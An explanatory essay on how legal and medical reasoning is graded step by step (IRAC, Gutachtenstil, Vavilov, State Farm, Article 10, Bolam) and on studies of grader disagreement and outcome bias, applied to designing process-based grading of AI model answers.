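An invented statute reads: "The keeper of an animal must pay the owner of any property that the animal damages." Ben goes abroad for six weeks and leaves his dog with his neighbour Anna, who buys its food and decides when it goes out. In the fourth week the dog chews the saddle of Carla's bicycle, and Carla wants Anna to pay for a new saddle. In one of two earlier cases, also invented, the court held that a farmer who had taken in a stray dog for a year was its keeper. In the other, the court held that a friend who had walked a dog for one afternoon was not its keeper.

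A student in a common-law country would answer in IRAC form (issue, rule, application, conclusion). A German student would use the *Gutachtenstil*, which applies four steps to each element of the statute: *Obersatz* (the proposition to examine), *Definition*, *Subsumtion* (tying the facts to the definition) and *Ergebnis* (result).

| Step | IRAC | Gutachtenstil, for the element "keeper" |
|---|---|---|
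| Issue / Obersatz | Was Anna the dog's keeper when it damaged the saddle? | Anna would have to have been the dog's keeper. |
| Rule / Definition | A keeper must pay for damage. The farmer was a keeper, and the friend was not. | A keeper is someone who controls an animal and bears the cost of its upkeep for more than a passing period. |
| Application / Subsumtion | Like the farmer, Anna fed the dog and controlled its day. Unlike him, she expected to give it back. Still, six weeks of full care is closer to his case than to one afternoon's walk. | Anna decided when the dog went out and paid for its food. She had agreed to do so for six weeks, which is more than a passing period. |
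| Conclusion / Ergebnis | Anna was probably the keeper and must pay Carla. | Anna was the dog's keeper. |

The German student still has to examine whether the dog damaged the saddle and whether Carla owns the bicycle. German judges write their decisions in the reverse order, giving the result first and then the reasons, in a style called *Urteilsstil*.

The two answers also use different kinds of rule. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) explain in *BenGER* that common-law reasoning proceeds mainly by analogy to earlier cases, while German lawyers derive the result from the elements of a written norm. Each method makes some mistakes easier to see.

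Suppose that, in the facts given, Carla had rented the bicycle. She isn't its owner, so she has no claim under this statute, whoever the dog's keeper was. The IRAC answer above misses this because it only addresses who the keeper was. A more careful student would have written a second IRAC on ownership, but the layout doesn't prompt one. The Gutachtenstil requires four separate steps for every element, so an examiner would quickly notice if an element was missing.

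Another mistake is to leave out the facts, as in "A keeper is someone who controls an animal and bears the cost of its upkeep. Anna was therefore the keeper." The definition is sound and the result may be right, but the student has not said what Anna did. Nagl and colleagues warn that fluent writing can mask a missing Subsumtion. An examiner who knows the layout looks for a fact between the definition and the result, and would find none in this answer.

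IRAC makes it easier to spot a one-sided comparison. *MASLegalBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls the application the core of the method, because there the writer explains why each rule does or does not apply, often arguing both sides. If a student compares Anna with the farmer and never mentions the friend, a reader can see the omission from the student's own statement of the rule. A reader can also see when a rule first appears in the conclusion, which should not introduce new law.

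Neither layout protects against a false premise. A student could make up the farmer's case, or misstate the definition, and still have all four parts in place. To catch the error, the examiner must know the law or look it up. The grading of admission notes had the same weakness, since a note with the wrong blood pressure for the patient could still score 9 out of 10.

### Marks for a defensible answer

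Anna's case could go either way, because six weeks falls between an afternoon and a year. Two students who reach opposite conclusions can both earn high marks if they define the term, use the facts and address the opposing argument. A third student who reaches the examiner's preferred conclusion without using the facts should score lower than either.

Examining bodies have rules that give weight to legal reasoning apart from its result. The essay instructions for California's bar examination have long warned candidates that an answer containing only conclusions will earn little credit. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 1991 that the constitution bars examiners from marking an answer wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons.

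Nagl and colleagues wrote a marking scheme, modelled on German practice, for human graders and LLM judges. Only one of its ten headings covers whether the result is correct. The others include spotting the issues, citing the right legal basis, applying the law to the facts, and spending the most effort on the hardest points. Seven headings that follow the steps of the Gutachtenstil carry 90 of the 100 points. The total converts to the German scale of 0 to 18, on which 50 points earn a 4, the lowest pass. The scale is strict, and about 30% of candidates fail the first state examination.

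Even this scheme does not fully separate reasoning from result. If the graders' reference solution makes Anna the keeper, a strict grader could take off points under "correctness" for the opposite answer. The 1991 ruling would forbid that in a real examination if the student had argued the point well.

A defensible answer can also cut the analysis short. A student who decides that Anna was not the keeper has settled the claim and has no reason to discuss ownership, so an examiner with marks set aside for ownership has nothing to mark. German students solve this with a *Hilfsgutachten*, an auxiliary opinion that continues the analysis on the assumption that the first answer was wrong. Anyone who writes step criteria for an AI model's legal answers will face the same problem, and could solve it by telling the model to continue on the same assumption. German examiners still give the same script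 widely different marks.

### When a court rejects a defensible decision

When judges review a lower court's decision and agree with the result, they can replace bad reasons with better ones. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that American judges may not do this for a government agency and can uphold its action only on the grounds it relied on when it acted. Canadian judges work under a similar restriction.

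The leading Canadian decision is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies posing as a Canadian couple. Canada gives citizenship to almost everyone born there, with an exception for the children of diplomats and of any "other representative or employee in Canada of a foreign government". In 2014 the Registrar of Citizenship decided that the exception covered spies and cancelled Vavilov's citizenship certificate.

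Under *Vavilov*, judges normally ask whether such a decision was reasonable. They do not work out the correct answer and compare the official's answer with it. They begin with the official's written reasons and look for two kinds of serious flaw:

- The reasons may not hold together. The official may have argued in a circle, posed a false dilemma or drawn a conclusion that cannot follow from the analysis, or a reader may be unable to tell how the official reasoned on a critical point.
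- The decision may be untenable in light of the law and the facts. Judges can consider the governing statute, other relevant law, the principles of statutory interpretation, the evidence, the parties' arguments, the agency's past decisions and the effect on the person concerned.

The Registrar's decision failed on the second ground. The Court held that she could not reasonably apply the exception to children whose parents had no diplomatic privileges or immunities.

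Judges are supposed to overlook small mistakes. The Court said that review is not a "line-by-line treasure hunt for error", and that officials need not answer every argument or make a finding on every subordinate element. An examiner marking a Gutachtenstil answer is much stricter. A student loses marks for skipping the ownership of the bicycle, whereas an official deciding the same dispute could skip it if nobody had raised it. The Court reasoned that requiring officials to write out every element would paralyse government agencies. This concern applies less to an AI model, which can add a sentence on every element with very little extra computation, although someone still has to read the result.

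Two of the nine judges, Rosalie Abella and Andromache Karakatsanis, agreed that Vavilov should win but objected to the majority's method. They feared that its list of legal and factual considerations would become a checklist for line-by-line review. The majority replied that the list was not a checklist and that the weight of each consideration depends on the context. A developer who scored the seven considerations separately would be using the list in a way that neither group of judges wanted.

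Even a result that a judge could have accepted "cannot stand if it was reached on an improper basis", in the Court's words. The Court cited its own 2018 decision in a case involving Delta Air Lines, where it set aside an agency's decision because of the reasoning, although the outcome may have been reasonable. Judges usually send such a case back, and the official may then reach the same result for better reasons. They can decline to send it back when only one outcome is possible, as the Court did in Vavilov's case. If an official gave no reasons and had no duty to give any, and the record doesn't explain the decision, judges have little to examine except the outcome.

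Good reasons can also lead a court to uphold a decision. The day after *Vavilov*, the Court upheld a ruling in a dispute between Canada Post and its union. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Correcting reasonableness*, the majority relied on the fact that the decision-maker had considered the provision's text, context and purpose, and the submissions he had received.

### The American version

American courts set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, traces the duty to give adequate reasons back more than a century. Pierce treats Justice White's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983) as the famous, demanding statement of that duty.

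The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had required carmakers to fit new cars with either airbags or automatic seatbelts, but it dropped the requirement in 1981, before it took effect. The agency had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but manufacturers now planned to use automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could easily detach most of these belts permanently. The agency concluded that the requirement would cost about $1 billion and that it could no longer count on a significant safety benefit.

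Even if all of that was true, it did not justify the agency's decision. If people would detach the belts, the obvious response was to stop accepting detachable belts and require airbags, which the agency still considered effective. White noted that the agency's statement did not contain a single sentence about that option. The lawyers defending the decision raised problems with airbags in small cars and the risk of a public backlash. The Court disregarded both points because the agency had not made them.

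White listed four faults that normally make a rule arbitrary: the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of view. An agency must also show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. A court will not reject a rule for clumsy writing if it can reasonably follow the agency's reasoning. *Vavilov* and *State Farm* therefore overlap a good deal, but White named omissions as a separate fault, and the Court decided the airbag question on that ground.

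The rule against substitute reasons is older and comes from two cases about one company. The first is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering their plans to reorganise it. The Commission refused to let them convert those shares into stock in the new company, as other holders could, citing principles it believed courts had already established. The Court found that courts had established no such principles and struck down the order, even though the Commission might have made other findings to support it.

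The Commission reconsidered the matter and reached the same result, this time relying on the statute and its own experience with reorganisations. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order. The Court explained that Congress had given the decision to the Commission, and that judges who supplied a better reason would be taking over the Commission's job.

Better reasoning led to a different result after *State Farm*. According to a later U.S. Department of Justice brief, the government adopted a new standard requiring automatic protection in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986. In *Chenery*, the Commission reached the same result for new reasons. It may have been persuaded by those reasons, or it may have looked for reasons to support a result it already wanted. Judges could not tell which from the record. The problem is worse with an AI model, because a model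 whose reasons fail a check can produce new ones for the same answer within seconds.

### Free expression in four steps

One legal test already comes in the form of ordered steps. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but allows states to restrict it under certain conditions. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, set out the European Court of Human Rights' analysis as four questions. Imagine that a city fines a blogger for calling the mayor corrupt:

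1. **Interference.** Did a public authority restrict the expression? The fine did.
2. **Lawfulness.** Did the restriction have a basis in law that the blogger could look up, and could she foresee how it might apply to her?
3. **Legitimate aim.** Did the restriction serve one of the purposes listed in Article 10, such as national security, the prevention of crime or the protection of reputation? The city can point to the mayor's reputation.
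4. **Necessity.** Was the fine necessary in a democratic society, which mainly means proportionate to its aim?

A Council of Europe guide calls this a three-part test and starts with lawfulness, because the other questions arise only if there has been an interference.

A grader can use the order of the steps to see which errors matter. If the fine had no legal basis, it violated Article 10, and the Court need not weigh it against the mayor's reputation. The conclusion that the city acted properly depends on steps 2, 3 and 4 together, so an error in any of them undermines it, whereas the conclusion that the city violated the article requires the city to fail only one step and can survive an error about another. Scoring the whole argument by its lowest step score, as some process reward models do, would suit the first conclusion but be too harsh on the second.

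The steps differ greatly in difficulty. In most cases a lawyer can answer the first in a sentence, and governments can nearly always name an aim from the list. The fourth takes much more work. The European Court of Human Rights says in its 163-page guide to Article 10 that judges must read the exceptions strictly and that the need for a restriction must be convincingly established. How convincing the case must be in a particular dispute depends on a large body of earlier judgments. Raina and colleagues therefore had graders record whether each step was present, then rate from 1 to 5 how thoroughly the answer dealt with it, using the Court's own analysis for comparison.

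### Which norms can a grader check one step at a time?

Each of the other legal norms also raises some questions that a grader can answer from one part of the text and the file, and others that require considering the whole argument.

| Norm | Decidable step by step | Needs overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| IRAC and Gutachtenstil | Does the answer address each element and tie it to a fact? Does the cited case exist? | Is the earlier case similar enough to this one? |
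| *Vavilov* | Did the official respond to the main argument on each side? | Is the flaw serious enough to sink the decision? |
| *State Farm* and *Chenery* | Did the agency discuss the airbags-only option? Did it give this reason when it decided? | Is the explanation good enough? |
| Article 10 | Did a public authority interfere? Is the aim on the list? | Was the interference proportionate? |

In *State Farm*, all nine justices agreed that the agency should have explained why it did not require airbags, but they split five to four on whether it had adequately explained its doubts about detachable belts. White thought the agency had overlooked inertia: a reattached automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it again, so people who wear belts only occasionally might wear them more. Justice William Rehnquist and three others found the agency's explanation adequate, "while by no means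 a model". One case is limited evidence that the two kinds of question produce different levels of agreement, but the justices had the same record and legal test for both.

The questions in the middle column are easy to answer only once someone has written them. White did not require agencies to discuss every conceivable alternative, but this agency had to discuss airbags because it had already approved them under the standard it was scrapping. A grader with no legal training could search the agency's statement for a discussion of airbags, but it took a lawyer to see that one was required. This suggests that in AI oversight, a lawyer could list the points an answer must cover and a cheaper grader, human or machine, could look for them. The lawyer would have to write a new list for every type of case, and perhaps for every case.

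A grader can check citations without such a list by looking up each case in a legal database, whatever the dispute is about. Citing a nonexistent case is an error under any theory of law. It is harder to check whether a real case supports the point, because someone has to read it. Even people who have read the case may disagree about whether it is a good analogy, as with Anna, the farmer and the friend.

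A grader could break proportionality down further by asking whether the answer discusses the size of the fine, the public interest in the blogger's accusation, and whether a milder measure would have protected the mayor. These step criteria are useful because a superficial answer would fail them. But a model could discuss all three and still give a small harm to the mayor's reputation more weight than a serious restriction on political speech. The mistake would then be in how the model weighed the factors, not in any of the three steps.

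## Do expert graders agree, and can they ignore how the case turned out?

A fair grader judges a decision by what the decision-maker knew at the time and reaches much the same verdict as other competent graders. Experiments show that doctors and lawyers often disagree with each other and let the outcome influence their judgment. Criteria for grading each step don't automatically remove these problems, because people write the criteria, and people or models trained on people's marks apply them.

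### The same decision with a different ending

Outcome bias means rating a decision as better or worse because of how it turned out, when the outcome adds no information about the decision. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 undergraduates a set of medical decisions to rate. One case involved a 55-year-old man with chest pain who could have a bypass operation. It would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His doctor went ahead, and the man survived a successful operation in one version of the case and died in the other. The students rated the thinking behind the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

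Students rated the doctor's decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs, the successful version scored 0.70 points higher on average. Students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of comparisons, the failed one higher in 9.3%, and the two equally in the rest. Each student saw both versions, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the true effect may be larger. In related experiments, students said when asked that outcomes should not count, but their ratings still followed the outcomes.

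Baron and Hershey told the students the odds because a bad result can be evidence of a bad decision. If a patient dies and the file contains little information, a reviewer may reasonably suspect that the doctor knew of a danger and ignored it. A reviewer who already knows everything relevant that the doctor knew has no basis for that inference.

Specialists are also influenced by how a case turned out. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which patients were injured under anesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, whether the care was appropriate. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage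 points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the anesthesiologists rated the care significantly more harshly when the injury was permanent.

Some of these anesthesiologists may have inferred from a permanent injury that the doctor had made a mistake the summary left out. That would be more defensible than simple bias, but still wrong here, because the researchers had invented half the outcomes. Changing the outcome moved a doctor's chance of a favourable review by almost a third, even though the doctor's actions were the same.

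The obvious remedy is to hide the outcome from graders. This is hard in a malpractice claim, which exists only because someone was hurt, but easy with an AI system, because a developer can show graders only the record up to the moment of the decision. Developers would also have to decide whether to show graders reference answers. Lightman's labellers saw the correct final answer while marking each step. In mathematics that answer helps to show whether a step is wrong, but in medicine, knowing whether the patient survived does not help to show whether a risk was reasonable to take.

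When reviewers must know the outcome, Credentialing Resource Center's *Reduce outcome bias through focused reviewer questions* recommends giving them case-specific questions about the process of care. Caplan's anesthesiologists had no such questions and relied on their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the questions would help.

Outcomes are more informative when pooled across many cases. One death after an operation with an 8% death rate is weak evidence about the decision to operate, but 200 deaths in 1,000 such operations would be strong evidence that the 8% figure was wrong for those patients. A hospital could therefore hide outcomes from the people who grade individual cases and still use pooled outcomes to check the grading criteria.

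### How often do reviewers agree?

In *Variation in expert opinion in medical malpractice review*, pairs of anesthesiologists reviewed 103 malpractice claims and agreed on 62% of them. For peer review, in which doctors assess colleagues' work, *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* cites a meta-analysis by Goldman with an average weighted kappa of 0.31 and a systematic review by Lilford and colleagues with kappas from 0.32 to 0.70. *Development and evaluation of a standardized peer-training* reports that researchers often treat 0.7 as the threshold for good reliability and that peer review often falls below it.

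In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anesthesiologists reviewed 48 reports and agreed on the appropriateness of care more often than chance would predict (p < 0.0001). With so many reviewers, even weak agreement can be highly statistically significant, so the p-value doesn't tell a hospital that relies on one reviewer how often a second would agree.

Reviewers of hospital records also tend to agree more about outcomes, such as whether a patient was harmed, than about errors in the process of care. This is a difficulty for process supervision, because its graders have to judge the process, which is the harder task.

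### Sixteen marks for one law exam

German law examiners work with a much stricter format than most peer reviewers, since the Gutachtenstil prescribes what students write and in what order. Hufeld (2024), in *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("Every marking a different grade"), tested whether this format produces consistent marks. He sent 15 students' answers to a practice exam about the withdrawal of a restaurant licence to 23 graders, who each marked ten scripts, giving 230 marks. All the graders had the suggested solution, but Hufeld gave them no instructions on how to mark.

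Each script received 15 or 16 separate marks on a scale of 0 to 18, and the highest was on average 6.47 points above the lowest. One script's marks ranged from 4 to 14. Another got a 2 from one grader, a clear fail, and an 11 from another, a very respectable pass. Four scripts had a failing average, but 27 of their 61 marks were passes.

The range somewhat overstates the problem for a typical student, because it depends on the two most extreme of about 16 graders. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from a script's average, was 1.85 points. If marks follow a bell curve with that spread, two graders picked at random would differ by about two points on average. Hufeld made the same assumption and estimated that only 42% of marks would fall within one point of the script's average. He used a one-point margin because Bavarian examiners accept a two-point gap between two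 graders and take the mean.

Some graders were stricter than others, with averages from 4.7 to 10 points, though not all of them marked the same scripts. Strictness does not explain all the disagreement, because one grader gave the lowest mark on two scripts and the highest on a third. An exam office can correct for a grader who is always two points too harsh, but not for one who likes an answer that colleagues dislike.

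Disagreement among examiners also complicates testing an LLM judge, because a judge that disagrees with one examiner may agree with another. Nagl and colleagues therefore treat legal marks as a distribution of plausible expert opinions. They collected three blind reviews of each solution in their validation sample and tested whether the LLM judge differed more from the human graders than those graders differed from one another.

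### What physicians disagreed about in HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well AI models answer health questions, comes with physicians' yes-or-no judgments on whether an answer met a written criterion. This task is close to applying step criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, an AI answer and a criterion, and nearly all cases had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of cases as meeting the criterion, so much of their agreement could be chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out at a little under 0.4.

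Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the yes-or-no labels by source:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else (the residual) | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The low figure for physicians means few were consistently lenient or harsh. The figure for criteria means some are easier to meet than others. The residual includes whatever depends on the particular case, such as how a physician happened to read an answer that day.

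The 81.8% is a share of variance, not the share of cases on which physicians disagreed. It includes differences between the answers being graded as well as disagreement, because the analysis has no separate term for the individual case. Suppose one AI answer tells a man with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, another doesn't, and every physician marks both correctly. The labels differ although the physicians agree, and that difference goes into the residual. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the whole residual as inconsistency in judgment, which overstates how much physicians disagree.

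Their other figures allow a rough correction. When pairs of graders disagree on 22% of cases, the variance between graders of the same case is half of that, or 0.11, which is about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% that comes from some graders being stricter overall leaves about 59% of the total, or roughly 70% of the residual. This share is disagreement about the same case, and the rest of the residual is real differences between cases.

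That is still a lot of disagreement, and hardly anything predicted it. The choice of criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. No medical specialty differed significantly from any other after statistical correction. A model using numerical representations of the full text did no better than chance at predicting which cases physicians would disagree on.

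Missing information was one of the few useful predictors. A separate group of physicians had already sorted some of the prompts by type of uncertainty:

| Type of uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.55, while genuine medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. This is surprising, since one would expect doctors to disagree most where medicine is unsettled.

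A likely explanation is that graders fill gaps in the file with their own assumptions, so they are in effect grading different patients. Suppose the kidney patient's file contains a creatinine of 1.6 but no earlier reading, and the model assumes her baseline was normal. One grader passes the step because the assumption seems sensible, and another fails it because the model should have asked. When the evidence itself is unsettled, both graders may know that and can agree that a good answer would say so.

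This comparison is limited because HealthBench applies different criteria to different kinds of prompt, and the reported analysis does not adjust for this. Criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement rate, at 30.0%, and criteria about hedging had the lowest, at 19.2%. Physicians may have found it harder to judge whether an answer asked for enough information, regardless of what was missing from the prompt. The uncertainty categories also explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

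Much of the remaining disagreement may come from individual graders being inconsistent. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how often a grader would change their own grade. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of pathologists who re-read breast biopsies. On samples with atypia, a borderline abnormality, the pathologists repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

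### Point schemes, training and anchors

In *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata* ("AI support and raw-point schemes"), Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the spread that their co-author Hufeld had found. Fourteen graders marked the same 16 scripts from an administrative law exam in Munich. Six had only the model solution. The other eight also had a scheme allotting points to each section of the solution and a table for converting the total to the 0–18 scale.

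| Average per script | Without scheme | With scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mark minus lowest | 5.25 | 2.94 |
| Standard deviation | 2.01 | 1.08 |
| Highest minus lowest, scripts averaging below 4 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

On one weak script, the graders without the scheme gave marks from 0 to 6, while all eight with the scheme gave a 2 or a 3. The group with the scheme was larger, which would normally widen its range, so the comparison if anything understates the benefit. But the study covers only one exam and 14 graders, and Strecker and colleagues don't say whether they assigned graders to the two groups at random.

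Graders can disagree even when the criteria are explicit. HealthBench uses written criteria that each cover a small part of an answer, yet agreement (kappa) is below 0.4. Many of the criteria call for a value judgment, and graders disagreed slightly more on those with more evaluative language. A criterion such as "compares the creatinine with the patient's own baseline" leaves less room for interpretation than "asks for enough information". Dividing an answer into small parts helps most when each part also has a definite test.

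Training graders is often recommended. R-IDEA took 15 minutes to teach, but it mostly requires graders to count things. Training is less likely to help when graders understand the criterion but disagree about the case.

Anchors, such as a description of each score or a known complication rate, give graders a fixed point of comparison. McClellan and Brook (1992), in *Appropriateness of Care*, show why doctors may need one. Eight experts had rated whether carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear a neck artery and prevent strokes, was appropriate for various kinds of patient. For 45 of these kinds of patient, McClellan and Brook asked the same experts to estimate the chance of a stroke and other outcomes with and without the operation, then used the estimates to calculate how appropriate the operation was.

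If the experts had based their overall ratings on their own estimates, the two rankings would have matched. For six of the eight experts, the rankings had no significant positive correlation, and the correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.45. One cause was that experts expected seriously ill patients to do badly with or without surgery. For example, an expert might estimate such a patient's risk of stroke at 30% without surgery and 29% with it. Surgery would lower the risk by only one percentage point, but the expert might still call it appropriate because the patient's risk is high.

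The experts' relative estimates for common kinds of patient agreed very well with observed stroke rates. McClellan and Brook therefore proposed using outcome data to anchor the overall judgments. For a step criterion, this would mean giving the grader the published rates and asking whether the answer compares the risk with and without surgery. Pooled outcomes would then inform the standard without the grader learning how the case turned out.

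### Do stricter criteria drop what matters?

Graders can agree perfectly on a measure that says nothing about quality, such as the number of words in a legal opinion. Critics of detailed criteria fear a milder form of this problem, in which examiners score what is easy to identify and miss the judgment that distinguishes a good lawyer or doctor. Defenders of script concordance tests moved toward this problem when they removed questions on which the experts disagreed.

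The Munich marks allow a partial check on whether the scheme left out something that graders normally value. If it had, the two groups should have ranked the scripts differently, but their average marks for each script correlate at about 0.96. The averages differed by 0.85 points on a typical script and never by more than 2. The scheme greatly reduced the scatter between individual graders while leaving the average marks almost unchanged.

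One reason may be that the scheme left room for judgment. Martin Heidebach, who set the exam and wrote the scheme, gave graders wide discretion in the sections where legal method mattered most. Graders could still disagree about the quality of an argument, but this could affect only the points for that section. Without the scheme, a grader who disliked one argument could deduct as many points as they wanted from the script's total.

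Sixteen scripts from one course are too few to settle the matter. Strecker and colleagues say that schemes suit exams with a standard structure, as in public law, better than exams that depend on value judgments. A scheme is most likely to disadvantage original arguments that its author did not foresee, and such arguments are probably rare in a practice exam. Heidebach's marks were closer to those of the graders who had the scheme, but this is weak evidence of quality because he wrote the scheme and used it himself. Nobody checked whether the more consistent marks better predicted who would become a good lawyer.

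Adding up points is also a problem because some examiners would fail a student for a single grave mistake, whatever else the answer contained, and they disagree about which mistakes are grave enough. Strecker and colleagues suggest naming these errors in advance and either deducting points for them or letting the grader override the total. They also suggest minimum scores for essential parts of the answer. A developer who combines step scores for an AI model has to make the same choices, and graders will choose differently if the criteria don't specify what to do.

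### When respectable experts differ

Courts must decide whether a doctor was negligent even when doctors disagree about proper practice. English law has a rule for such cases from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy, which uses an electric current to induce a seizure, and the convulsions fractured his hips. His doctor had neither given him a muscle relaxant nor had staff hold him down. Some psychiatrists routinely used relaxants, while others avoided them because they carried a small risk of death. Psychiatrists also disagreed about restraint. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in that field accepts as proper, even if another body disagrees. The jury found for the hospital.

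Critics complained that under this rule the profession could excuse almost anything by finding a few experts to defend it. The House of Lords set a limit in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties suffered severe brain damage after a doctor failed to come when nurses called. The health authority admitted this was negligent, but the doctor said she would not have put a breathing tube into his windpipe even if she had come. So the judges had to decide whether withholding the tube would also have been negligent. Five experts said any competent doctor would have used it, and three disagreed.

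The Lords held that a judge may reject expert opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis. The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. The Lords expected such rejections to be rare, and they accepted the three experts' view in this case, so the family lost. They did not base their decision on the severity of the boy's injury or on the fact that five other experts disagreed with those three.

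Script concordance scoring gives a minority view partial credit. Under *Bolam*, the law fully protects such a view if it is responsible, but under *Bolitho* it does not protect a view that has no logical basis. German examiners similarly accept a well-argued minority view as defensible. The legal approach is clearly better for a training reward, because partial credit would teach a model to favour the more popular of two views even when both are sound.

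A step criterion can do the same by testing how the answer makes the choice. In Bolam's case, the criterion "gives a muscle relaxant" would have failed every psychiatrist of one school. "Weighs the risk of fracture against the risk of the relaxant" would have passed careful doctors of both schools and failed a doctor who had considered neither risk. Graders may be able to apply such a criterion consistently, since in the HealthBench figures physicians agreed about as often on questions with genuine medical ambiguity as on those with no uncertainty.

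When two graders disagree about a step, someone should first check whether they made different assumptions about a fact missing from the file. If so, the criterion needs to specify what the model should do without that fact. If the graders have the same facts but belong to different responsible schools of thought, the step should pass. A majority vote would hide which of these reasons explains the disagreement.

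*Bolam* was designed to decide who pays compensation, so it sets a minimum and does not identify the best treatment. What it accepts also changes with medical opinion. Muscle relaxants later became routine in electroconvulsive therapy, so a criterion that accepted treatment both with and without them in 1957 would be wrong today. *Bolam* also no longer governs what British doctors must tell patients. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), they have had to disclose material risks and reasonable alternatives, whatever their colleagues usually do. An AI system that chose one respectable treatment and never mentioned the other could pass a criterion modelled on *Bolam* without giving the patient information that a doctor is legally required to disclose.

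## Do good doctors and judges actually reason in the steps they are graded on?

An experienced doctor often recognises a disease before working through the findings that point to it, and some judges admit to choosing an outcome first and finding the legal argument afterwards. The steps on an examiner's mark sheet may therefore be a better description of how professionals justify a conclusion than of how they reach it. If so, a passed step is limited evidence of how a doctor, a judge or an AI model reached a conclusion.

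### Skill that varies from case to case

For *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka watched physicians interview actors playing patients to find out what good diagnosticians do differently. They compared doctors whom colleagues considered outstanding with other doctors. Both groups worked in much the same way. They thought of a handful of possible diagnoses within minutes, then looked for findings to test them. A doctor's success on one case poorly predicted success on the next.

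Researchers call this content specificity or context specificity, and many have concluded that no general diagnostic skill exists. *Virtual patients in the acquisition of clinical reasoning skills* states that generic problem-solving skills "do not exist" and that competence depends on the content of the problem. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* quotes Christine McGuire, who in 1985 called the general skill a "chimera" that examiners kept pursuing despite the evidence. McGuire also doubted that doctors were testing hypotheses. Diagnoses that "pop" into a doctor's head within moments seemed to her more like pattern matching. Elstein later came to doubt the hypothesis-testing theory too.

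A step criterion such as "considers several diagnoses and tests each one" can't distinguish strong doctors from weak ones, because both do it. "Compares the creatinine with the patient's own baseline" is more likely to distinguish them, because it requires knowledge about kidneys. But a doctor or model that meets this criterion may still be poor at diagnosing heart disease, so an examiner needs different criteria and new cases for each area of medicine.

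### Experts who leave steps out

With routine patients, expert doctors mostly match the new case to cases they have seen before and collect less information than a beginner would. They save deliberate analysis for rare diseases and unusual presentations. Schmidt, Norman and Boshuizen proposed in *A cognitive perspective on medical expertise* that experts rely on "illness scripts", mental descriptions of typical or actual patients that contain relatively little about the underlying biology.

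This may explain an odd result called the intermediate effect. Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993), in *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall*, had people with different amounts of medical training study a case and write down what they remembered. People with intermediate training remembered more than either novices or experts. The difference disappeared when the researchers shortened the study time, which suggests that the intermediates had used the extra time to work through the details. Intermediates can also write fuller explanations of a disease than experts do.

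Schmidt and Boshuizen propose that experts "encapsulate" what they know. Asked about the kidney patient, an advanced student might write that the contrast dye narrowed the blood vessels in her kidneys, the lack of oxygen damaged the tubules, the kidneys then filtered less blood, and creatinine built up. A specialist might write "contrast nephropathy", a name that covers the whole chain. In *Knowledge encapsulation and the intermediate effect* (2000), Rikers, Schmidt and Boshuizen found that such summary concepts make up a growing share of people's explanations as their expertise increases, even outside their own specialty.

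A specialist who gives a short answer still knows the biology. Boshuizen and Schmidt (1992), in *On the Role of Biomedical Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning*, had people think aloud about a case and explain it afterwards, and found that experts had deeper biomedical knowledge than novices or intermediates. Experts can use that knowledge when pattern recognition fails, so written steps probably match their thinking more closely in difficult cases than in easy ones.

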